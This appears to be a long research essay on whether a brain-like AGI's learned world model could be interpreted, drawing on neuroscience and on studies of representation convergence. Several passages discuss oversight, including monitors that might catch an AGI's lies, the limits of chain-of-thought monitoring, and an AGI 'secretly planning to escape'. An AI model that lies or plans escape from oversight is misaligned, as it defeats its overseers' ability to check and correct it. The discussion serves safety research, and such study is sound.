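Byrnes thinks that people should stop leaning on this comparison. As he explains in *New Version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he kept meeting people who saw interpretability as a "silver bullet" for brain-like AGI, so in January 2026 he added a reply to *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*. Some of them argue that its world model would be easier to understand than a language model's. Byrnes calls this a "red herring", whether or not it is true, because four obstacles would remain:

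1. Some concepts, like the charismatic salesperson's rules of thumb, may resist description.
2. The world model would have millions of entries, and understanding even one might take careful study.
3. The system would keep learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to re-examine its beliefs and desires.
4. While they paused, a more careless firm would run its own AGIs at full speed and overtake them.

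Byrnes is right on the central point that it helps very little for a brain-like system to be easier to read than a transformer if a firm still can't read enough of it to rule out a dangerous plan. For example, if the firm can read only a tenth of what it needs, it gains very little from knowing that it could have read only a twentieth with a transformer.

However, the obstacles are not equally firm. The first rules out a complete explanation, but many safety questions don't need one. For example, a customer can notice that a salesperson wants to sell an extended warranty without being able to describe the technique. A consistent format, as hoped for in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, would get around the second obstacle, but nobody has found one. The closest existing approach is the natural language autoencoder, a single tool that translates any activity from its layer, but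 it makes many mistakes.

The third obstacle is a difference between the two systems that makes the brain-like one harder to read. The fourth is about competition and would apply to any inspection that takes time. Developers could avoid some of the delay by studying a saved copy while the original kept running, but they would always be reading an older version.

"Red herring" goes a little too far, because the design of the system affects how large the first three obstacles are. But being easier to read than a transformer would not make a brain-like AGI safe. Byrnes himself supports interpretability as one part of a plan.

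### What the comparison is still good for

One of those plans depends on how a brain-like system stores its values. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes this plan, which Byrnes proposed in 2023. Developers would prompt the system to think about something they want it to value, see which representations in the Learning Subsystem become active, and set the weights from those representations to the part that assigns value. These weights are the *w*'s in the equation for a Thought Assessor, which reward would otherwise shape. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still lists this as one of two "sketchy" approaches to alignment. His examples of desires that developers might install include wanting to follow the law and wanting to invent a better solar cell.

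The plan requires valence to have its own weights, which a brain-like AGI would have and a language model does not. It also requires the right concept to be active alone. If thinking about "following the law" also activates "not getting caught", both concepts receive the weight. Someone would have to check for this, which would be easier in a system whose concepts are well separated, but nobody would have to read the whole world model.

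Today's probes and causal interventions need only recordable activity, so they should also work on a brain-like AGI that runs on digital chips, at least until further learning makes them out of date. Monitoring written reasoning, another current method, might not work at all. A company that relied on this monitoring for safety would need a replacement before switching to a brain-like design.

### The two systems side by side

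The entries for transformers in this table are known. The last column gives the basis for each entry about brain-like AGI.

| Property | Today's transformers | Brain-like AGI | Basis for the brain-like entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Used in training, absent from the finished model | A written module that runs all the time | Follows from Byrnes's model of the brain |
| Learned values | Mixed with knowledge in the same weights | Valence has a known variable | Follows from the same model; conjecture that training keeps it separate |
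| Large-scale layout | Layers in a known order | Regions with known inputs and outputs | Known for brains, conjecture for a machine |
| Location of a given concept | Unknown until researchers search for it | Unknown until researchers search for it | Follows if the cortex learns from scratch |
| Tangling of concepts | Superposition is common | Perhaps less, if connections are sparse | Conjecture |
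| Recording and rerunning | Complete, apart from tiny rounding differences | The same on digital chips, much harder on analogue ones | Conjecture about the hardware |
| Steps of computation | Fixed number of layers for each token | Loops with no fixed limit | Known for the cortex, likely for a machine |
| Reasoning in words | Often, but incomplete | Optional | Conjecture |
| Weights during use | Fixed | Always changing | True by definition |
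| Interpretability tools | Several, all partial | None built or tested for it | Known, since no such system exists |

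## What does the difficulty of decoding the cortex show?

Neuroscientists have recorded from the cortex for more than sixty years, but nobody can yet look at a recording and list what the person or animal believes. A brain-like AGI would learn its world model by the same principles, so that model may be hard to read too. How hard depends on why the cortex is difficult to decode. Neuroscientists have very poor access to the cortex, whereas a company that ran an AGI on ordinary chips could log every number inside it. That access would solve the problem unless the cortex also organises its knowledge in a way that is hard to follow even with a perfect recording, in which case engineers who copied its design would copy that difficulty too.

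The evidence comes from brains and from one experiment on a computer chip. Applying it to AGI is a matter of inference.

### What neuroscientists can't get at

Most recordings of single neurons in humans come from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to find out where the seizures start. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 "units" from 17 such patients, each unit being one neuron or a few that the electrode can't tell apart. That is fewer than 100 units per patient, in a brain with roughly 86 billion neurons. Scanners cover the whole brain, but each reading averages over a great many neurons. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) explains that neighbouring neurons in the brain's memory regions usually respond to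 unrelated things, so the average doesn't show what any one of them is doing.

Wiring maps also have gaps. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review of such maps, warn that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of the connection. A map also leaves out the chemical signals that change how neurons respond, and it captures one brain at one moment. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring nearly 40 years ago. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, cite it as a case where a full map was not enough to explain behaviour. That map lacked the connection strengths, so the case does not show that complete information would fail to bring understanding.

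In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who has spent years reverse-engineering artificial neural networks, lists six advantages that make this work much easier than neuroscience. The last column below is a guess at which of them a brain-like AGI would keep.

| Advantage with artificial networks | In a brain | In a brain-like AGI on digital chips |
|---|---|---|
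| Record every neuron, for any number of inputs | A tiny, noisy sample | Yes |
| See every connection and its strength | Maps of small brains and pieces of larger ones, without strengths | Yes, though learning keeps changing the strengths |
| Study fewer distinct neurons, because many share the same weights | No sharing | Only if the designers build it in |
| Design the input that excites a neuron most, to learn what it detects | Only through an artificial stand-in for the brain | Probably, starting from a saved state |
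| Delete, activate or edit any part | Possible for some cells, with difficulty | Yes |
| Let many people study the same network | No, since every brain is different and access soon ends | Yes, with frozen copies, if the owner shares them |

In the image networks that Olah studied, a curve detector appears at every position in the picture with identical weights, so anyone who understands one copy understands them all. In the early layers, this weight sharing often cuts the number of distinct neurons by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of one well-known network, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Transformers also share weights, across the positions in a text. The cortex can't copy weights from one place to another, so a system that learned the way the cortex does would presumably learn each detector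 separately, with small differences. Its developers could record all of these neurons but would have far too many to study by hand.

Olah also sees it as a bonus that researchers studying artificial networks don't have to weigh the suffering of laboratory animals, although he wonders whether the networks themselves might at some point deserve moral consideration. That question would be harder to set aside for a machine that learned and reasoned like a person.

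### A chip with nothing hidden

Trying the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand can show how much difficulty remains even with perfect access. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it can run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal.

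They began with the classic lesion method, in which researchers damage a part of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, all three games failed. For another 200, two games failed, and for 186, only one did. The transistors perform elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, and sometimes only one game needed a particular operation. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

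The other methods did not do much better:

- Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording present five of them, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness.
- A statistical test of which parts influence which found, correctly, that the chip's registers affect its accumulator (both are small stores for numbers in use). For *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction.
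- When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them tells you very little about how the chip computes.

A good explanation of the chip fits in a sentence or two. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to the circuit that adds them, stores the result and starts again. None of the methods recovered that cycle, even though the recordings were perfect.

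Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from a microprocessor to the brain. A small team designed the chip over a few years, while brains evolved. A typical neuron also has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and large brains usually survive the loss of a single cell. But several of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor where the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing every time. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different doubt, which is that engineers understand a chip as a hierarchy of modules, and nobody knows whether the brain has one. If it doesn't, neuroscientists could fail this test and still be progressing towards whatever kind of understanding the brain allows.

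I think the design of the experiments is a bigger weakness. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so the chip was only starting them up. Jonas and Kording admit that the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running. They also started without an idea of what to look for, which is the most useful thing an engineer has. If they had started from the knowledge that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. The Dallas experiment on Claude, by comparison, began with a specific hypothesis about Texas and tested it by swapping in California. The chip study is good evidence that complete data and standard statistics aren't enough to understand such a system, but thousands of engineering students learn to understand one every year, so the study doesn't show that understanding it is impossible.

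He and his colleagues blame a narrow focus on parts. They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register computes sums, its procedure is to carry digits from one column to the next, and its parts may be gears or silicon. Someone who studied only the silicon would have a hard time discovering that the register adds. He and his colleagues think research on artificial networks has concentrated on the parts and neglected what the system computes.

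The makers of a brain-like AGI would have one big advantage over Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist, since they would have designed the machine themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. By that comparison, the makers would understand the AGI's architecture but not its learned weights, which correspond to *Donkey Kong* in Jonas and Kording's example.

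### Neurons that respond to mixtures

The contents of the cortex might be hard to read even if people could record enough of it. Findings from the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and following rules, suggest that single neurons there would remain confusing.

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. It then had to either recognise the sequence or recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Any of four objects could come first and any of the other three second, so with the two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

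Many of the recorded neurons responded to combinations of facts about a trial, rather than to a single fact such as "object C came first" or "this is a recall trial". One fired mostly for objects A and D, but only when they came second, after object C, in the recall task. Neuroscientists call this **mixed selectivity**. It resembles the difficulty with interpreting neurons in a transformer, and better electrodes would not remove it, because the mixing is in the neurons' responses themselves.

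The mixing also seems to be useful. Suppose an animal gets a reward after a blue cue followed by a square, or a green cue followed by a diamond, but not after the other two pairs. Let *a* be 1 for blue and 0 for green, and *b* be 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, so that the reward comes when exactly one of them is 1. Now take a downstream neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold *t*. If one input neuron signals *a* and another signals *b*, the weights have to satisfy

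w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  0 ≤ t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

This is impossible. The first three conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, and the fourth forbids that. But if a third neuron responds only to the mixture of blue and diamond, its activity is *ab*, and the sum

a + b − 2ab

is 1 for both rewarded pairs and 0 for the others. One mixed neuron has made the problem solvable in a single step.

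Rigotti and colleagues measured this flexibility by estimating how many ways of sorting 24 conditions into "yes" and "no" a simple weighted sum of the neurons' activity could produce. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sortings. After they enlarged the population with artificial neurons made from the same recordings, the number came close to this maximum. For a simulated population in which each neuron responded to only one aspect of the task, it was below 2⁸, or 256. In the recall task, the recorded neurons also supported fewer sortings when the monkeys made mistakes. That is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the animals relied on the mixing.

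Mixed selectivity can have a different cause from superposition, as the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests, though the two are easy to confuse. He and colleagues list mixed selectivity alongside neurons in artificial networks that respond to several unrelated things, as a problem common to both fields. Superposition is caused by a shortage of neurons, which can't explain the mixing in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, because their task had three aspects and the prefrontal cortex has millions of neurons. A brain-like AGI might therefore mix its concepts even if it had plenty of spare neurons.

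The difference also affects which tools would work. A sparse autoencoder represents activity as a sum of a few features. A neuron that responds to *ab* doesn't fit this form unless the dictionary has a separate entry for the combination. Ten aspects with four possible values each already have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million.

Probes that read the whole population at once do much better. With them, Rigotti and colleagues identified the task, the first object and the second object with close to 100% accuracy. They could identify the task even after adding noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks. So when mixing makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time, people may still be able to decode a variable from many neurons at once if they already know which variable to look for.

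Mixing may also fade with practice. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned the blue-square and green-diamond rule from scratch. At first the neurons responded to random mixtures of features, and the researchers could decode colour, shape and the rule. Later, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the rule remained as easy to decode as before. When the animals met new stimuli that followed the same rule, their neurons came to represent the old and new stimuli in the same format.

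Wójcik and colleagues also simulated randomly mixed neurons and trained a decoder to read the rule from trials with one colour, but it did no better than chance on trials with the other colour. When the neurons were devoted to the rule, the decoder worked on both colours. If a brain-like AGI learned in the same way, a probe might work reliably on what the AGI had learned long ago but fail without warning on what it had just learned. However, the monkeys practised a single rule for weeks. A system that used each concept in thousands of different tasks might benefit from keeping its neurons mixed.

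### What people have managed to read

The easiest neurons to interpret in the human brain are probably **concept cells**. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a famous one that fired for seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Concept cells also respond to a person's written or spoken name, so they can't be responding only to a visual feature such as a hairstyle.

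Niediek and colleagues give some idea of how common concept cells are. They showed their patients 100 to 150 pictures in each screening session. Of the 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these (6% of all units) also responded to the written name. The patients then learned and retold a short story about the people and things in the pictures. During the retelling, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active before the patients said the corresponding name, with no picture on the screen. The true share of concept cells could be much higher than 6%, because the screening would miss a neuron that represents a patient's dentist if no picture showed the dentist. But a neuron that responded to only one of 150 pictures might respond to several of 10,000.

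Concept cells seem to keep the same meaning across contexts. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports that 97% of the neurons that responded to a person or place responded the same way in two different stories. Other researchers have argued that some of these cells respond to visual similarity rather than to concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this claim showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for what counted as a response. Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells, so he is not a neutral judge. However, visual similarity would not explain the cells' responses to names.

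Even so, the label "Jennifer Aniston" may be too simple. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, though all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They think this pattern reflects a personal association. An inspector who had tested only Mr. T would have mislabeled the cell.

Concept cells sit in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for remembering events. The rest of the cortex stores general knowledge in a more distributed form, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga suggest that concept cells act as pointers to it. If so, the brain has something like the index that transformers lack. Someone reading that index could tell that a person was thinking about Aniston, but would have to look elsewhere for what the person believed about her. Artificial networks can form similar neurons.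 In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah describes "multimodal neurons" of a kind that researchers had previously seen only in humans.

The best case of real explanation comes from the fruit fly's sense of direction. In the fly's brain, a ring of compass neurons has one active patch, or "bump", whose position represents the direction the fly is facing. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how the bump keeps up when the fly turns in the dark:

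1. The compass neurons send the bump's position to a second group of neurons, which has a left half and a right half.
2. Each half becomes more active when the fly turns to its own side.
3. Both halves send signals back to the ring, but not to where the bump came from. The left half's signals arrive slightly clockwise of it and the right half's slightly counterclockwise.
4. When the fly turns left, the left half is stronger and pulls the bump clockwise. The bump has now moved by about as much as the fly has.

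The researchers recorded both groups in walking flies and found that activity in the two halves followed the flies' turns. They then blocked the second group's output and confirmed that the compass neurons depend on it. The mechanism is easy to follow, and we can use it to predict what will happen if part of it breaks.

It had several advantages, though. Theorists had proposed rings of this kind for rats years earlier, so the researchers knew what to look for. The circuit represents a single number, and the same cell types are in the same places in every fly. Wiring maps have since helped researchers understand other fly circuits. For example, Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of visual neuron whose mirror-image wiring suggested a switch that the fly's aggression could influence, and experiments confirmed it. Flies develop most of these circuits without much learning. In a brain-like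 AGI, their closest equivalent would be the hand-written Steering Subsystem.

*A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) supports a more hopeful view of learned circuits. Mitchell and Webb derived five rules from the fly's steering circuit and simulated circuits with quite different wiring that obeyed the rules and worked identically. If learned circuits are like this, an explanation of what a circuit does in one AGI could also apply to a second, even if none of the neuron labels carried over.

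Work on the cortex has also become more ambitious. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map covers more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, and the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A related project trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice, and the network could predict how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving dots. Also in 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used brain implants to decode sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. At best, the system got 74% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

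### Why a good decoder is not an explanation

If someone can turn brain activity into sentences, it is fair to ask what is left to explain. One answer starts from how little a successful decoder proves. Let *s* be a scene and *x = f(s)* the activity it causes in the eye. If different scenes always cause different activity, then any property *g(s)* of the scene has a perfect decoder:

g(s) = g(f⁻¹(x))

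A powerful enough decoder could determine from the eye's signals whether a picture shows a cake, a forged signature or a losing chess position. Its success would show only that the information was still present in those signals, since the decoder, not the eye, would have computed the answer. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and follow them up with interventions.

The speech implants do read something the brain uses, because they sit in regions that control speaking. But they decode words the person is preparing to say, and those words don't show why the person chose them or whether they are true. Training the decoder also requires labelled examples, which researchers get by asking volunteers to imagine particular sentences. Nobody will have recordings from an AGI labelled "secretly planning to escape" unless they deliberately create such plans and hope that the real ones look similar.

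Prediction has a similar limit, because the model of the mouse's visual cortex is itself a large network that nobody can fully explain. The model is very useful, since researchers can run unlimited experiments on it and check the interesting results in a mouse. But Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) note in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that people still call such models black boxes, even though researchers have full access to their parts and the models match brain responses impressively well. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta goes further in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, arguing that the more accurately these models predict, the less understanding they give.

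The mechanism of the fly's compass is both simple and predictive, so this trade-off isn't universal. But the compass only has to track one angle. For a world model that covers everything from tyres to mathematics, I expect Chirimuuta to be right more often than not. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, neuroscience and AI have partly swapped goals, with neuroscientists now ranking models by how well they predict recordings while some AI researchers look for mechanisms.

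A decoder can be useful for safety even if it doesn't explain how the system it decodes works. A monitor that reliably caught an AGI's lies would help operators even if they didn't know how the AGI produced those lies. But they could establish the monitor's reliability only in situations they had tested, and the AGI would keep learning things on which nobody had tested the monitor.

### What would carry over to a machine

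Most of what slows neuroscientists down would not apply to a brain-like AGI running on digital chips. Nobody has tried to read a cortex under such good conditions, so the slow progress on the cortex is only weak evidence that a brain-like AGI would be unreadable.

Several difficulties would remain. Neurons would probably still respond to mixtures, at least for recently learned material. Without shared weights, researchers would have an enormous number of distinct neurons to study. They would also lack a list of circuits to look for, which they had for the fly's compass and would have for a chip's adders. Brains also show representational drift, in which the neurons that represent a given thing gradually change, and a machine that never stopped learning might do the same.

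Transformers are better evidence about these remaining difficulties than the cortex is, because researchers already have nearly perfect access to them. Circuit tracing still failed on most of the prompts that researchers tried. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of a conference that year, Olah told neuroscientists that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. The attendee mostly agreed, and answered "maybe" to the question of whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

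Success in interpreting chatbots would not show that a brain-like AGI could be interpreted, however. Such a system would be as accessible as a transformer, so it should be far easier to study than a brain, but its contents might be as tangled as those of the prefrontal cortex. The recordings give no reason to expect it to be easier to study than a transformer that knew as much, except perhaps the concept cells, if the design included something like a hippocampus.

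Developers could test their interpretability methods before an AGI exists. Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists first try their methods on artificial systems whose workings they already know. AI researchers could do the same with a small brain-like learner trained in a simulated world. Since they would have written the world's rules, they could check whether their tools found those rules inside the learner, and how often the tools reported rules that did not exist.

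## Would brain-like learning produce concepts that people recognise?

Suppose that developers could find every concept inside a brain-like AGI. They would still have to work out what each one meant. People who expect this to be easy may be relying on any of these claims:

- The system would learn the same concepts as people, such as cakes, debts and promises, because it would learn in the same way.
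- Some of its concepts might be new, but people could come to understand them.
- Any capable learner ends up with much the same concepts, whatever its algorithm, because the world itself favours some ways of dividing it up.

If capable learners converge on the same concepts whatever their algorithm, brain-like learning adds little, because a transformer would learn those concepts too. Brain-like learning would matter most if learners with different algorithms formed different concepts from the same data. The evidence comes from mathematics, argument and from today's networks, few of which learn much like a brain.

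### Information that turns up everywhere

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has developed the case for convergence as the **natural abstraction hypothesis**. It holds that some facts about the world leave traces in many places, and that very different minds will form concepts for these facts.

In an online exchange with Wentworth, Byrnes doubted that anyone could define the concepts people care about in terms of objects in three-dimensional space, and asked where "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" or "daytime" would fit. Wentworth answered that a natural concept needs no location, and used daytime as an example. Someone who measures bright light outside their house can be fairly sure that it is also bright outside their office. The same information is available all over town, and "daytime" is a name for that information.

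Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain what they observe with latent variables, which are quantities they infer rather than see. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two parts of the world. A latent *Λ* is **natural** over them if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

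Mediation means that once you know *Λ*, you can learn nothing more about one part by studying the other. Redundancy means that you can work out *Λ* from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

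Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to *X₁* and *X₂*, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The proof begins with mediation, which requires everything the two parts have in common to pass through Bob's latent. If Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, both parts contain it, so Bob's latent must contain it too. For the converse, Bob could use *X₁* itself as his latent, since nothing in *X₁* is left to learn once you know *X₁*. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she can compute it from *X₁* alone. Bob could equally have used *X₂*, so she must be able to compute her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

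Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of the theorem. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias also determines that side, to within about 0.12 bits.

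If Alice is a person and Bob is an AGI, the theorem is encouraging. If "daytime" is natural and the other assumptions hold, the AGI's variables must contain enough information to compute it, however strange they look. But the theorem does not provide the function for computing it, so an inspector would still have to find that function, which could involve millions of neurons.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also strong, since people would build an AGI partly to predict things they can't. According to a comment under the online version of *Natural Latents*, the theorems do not always hold when the agents only roughly agree on what they will observe. Some parts of the world also have no natural latent. The paper's worked examples are things like gases and dice, and nobody has shown that honesty is a natural latent in the way that temperature is for a gas.

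The theorem also leaves open whether real learners would use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they would. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited memory or bandwidth would save space by using it. The information is also available in many places, so a system that relied on it would cope well if any one sensor failed. Both reasons apply to any learner, including transformers as much as brains.

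### How alike are today's networks?

Researchers have tested whether different networks converge. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision network with a language network, they gave one a set of pictures and the other the captions. For each picture, they listed the *k* others that the vision network represented most similarly, and did the same with the captions. The score for that picture is

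s = (number of items on both lists) / k

and the overall score is the average. Two networks that agreed perfectly would score 1.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that solved more tasks were more alike. Better language models also matched vision networks more closely, but the match reached only about 0.16 in a test with 1,024 pictures. This means that, on average, the two networks had fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours in common for each picture. A score of 0.16 is far above the 0.01 expected by chance, but still far from showing a shared model of reality.

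The score also depends heavily on how many pictures are in the pool. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, the closest match in both networks may be the only other car. In a large one, the closest match in the vision network can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the closest match in the language network is a caption about the same model of car. Agreement between networks trained on the same kind of data persisted in the larger pool, so the size of the pool alone did not cause the drop. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when Koepke and colleagues expanded each list to the nearest 1% of the pool. The networks therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

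They also found that the match stopped improving with recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the link between the match and performance returns when the captions are clean and informative enough. Both findings could be right, because better captions might restore the trend without producing agreement on details. Koepke and colleagues saw no such agreement even with richer captions.

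Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks get higher scores on several popular measures even if their contents are unrelated. Deeper networks benefit too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recomputed the score many times, and found a threshold *τ* that chance exceeded only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

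s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction weakened the link between a language model's ability and a common measure of overall similarity, from a correlation of 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself make the overall trend disappear, so they consider overall convergence an open question. The agreement about neighbours holds in both accounts, but Koepke and colleagues note that at 1,024 pictures it is mostly agreement about broad categories.

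The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes this agreement to the structure of the world, but the networks' shared training data and design could also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones were more alike (0.864 on a measure of overall similarity) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so its resemblance to another must come from the inputs, the architecture or the measure. After training, the models resembled each other more in how they processed the input than in the steps that turned it into an answer.

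*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence against the idea that language models converge on meanings. Three of four models clearly grouped concepts that people discuss together, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different on the page. Models that had converged on meanings should have grouped the synonyms easily. The result fits better with models that learn which words tend to appear near one another in human writing.

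Given this evidence, a brain-like AGI would probably have concepts close enough to "car" or "food" for an inspector to find with a probe. There is much less reason to expect it to draw finer distinctions, such as the one between persuading somebody and manipulating them, in the same place a person would.

### Do networks learn human concepts?

Agreement among networks would not help inspectors much if the networks disagreed with people. To compare the two, psychologists can show people and networks the same three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who sees a cake, a pie and a tyre will probably pick the tyre. From people's answers to millions of these questions, researchers can work out which properties people use to judge similarity.

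Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million of these judgements from language models and models that handle both text and images, covering 1,854 everyday objects. They could explain the choices with 66 dimensions, many of them easy for people to name, such as whether something is an animal or food. The models grouped objects much as people do. But they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many sentences about which things are alike, so we can infer little from this result about which concepts a learner would form on its own.

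Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) used the same task on a network trained to classify photographs. Its dimensions also looked easy to interpret at first, but closer comparison showed that they relied much more on appearance than people's do, and less on what a thing is and what it is for. An inspector could therefore give a dimension a sensible name, such as "food", without noticing that the network was responding partly to round shapes and warm colours.

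Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that vision networks also miss some of the broad groupings in human knowledge. They trained a model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust other networks, which then matched people better and handled unfamiliar images better. So a network's concepts can become more human without a change of learning algorithm, given the right data. The missing groupings are in some tension with the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues reported, though Koepke and colleagues compared networks with each other rather than with people.

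Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on some of the data a child gets. The data were 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six and 25 months, along with what adults said nearby. The network learned to associate words with what the video showed. It picked the picture that matched a word from a set of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

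The model learned some common nouns from recordings that covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, which suggests that a learner needs no special brain-like machinery to do this. However, the adults had already chosen which things to name, and "ball" is a much easier concept to learn than "promise".

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a brain-like algorithm. To do that, researchers would have to give the same experience to a brain-like learner and an ordinary network, and compare both with people. Until they do, the claim that brain-like learning would produce human concepts rests on the plausible idea that similar learners with similar experience should form similar concepts.

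### Concepts that people don't have yet

In the exchange with Wentworth, Byrnes raised the harder problem that a capable AGI would add its own concepts to its world model, including concepts for things that did not exist until it built them. Wentworth agreed, but expected the new concepts to be of the same kind as human ones. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow, but can understand it once they see some.

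Byrnes offered a less comfortable example, in which a stranger knocks on your door and asks permission to make "ems", human minds copied onto computers. You could understand the idea in a minute and still not know whether you care about the well-being of ems. To decide, you would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice your gut reactions. Byrnes thinks that an AGI would need something like human innate drives to do all this as a person would.

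Wentworth thinks that an AGI only needs to model human reasoning well enough to predict the answers people would give, and that it shouldn't otherwise reason like a human, because people make terrible mistakes by failing to ask the right questions. For example, someone who designs a cheap fusion generator might never ask whether it could also help people build bombs. Byrnes replied that a model of human reasoning good enough for this would itself be a human-like AGI, just labelled a "subroutine". Wentworth suspects, without much confidence, that the part of human thinking that produces values can be separated from the rest, but neither of them has a way to settle this yet.

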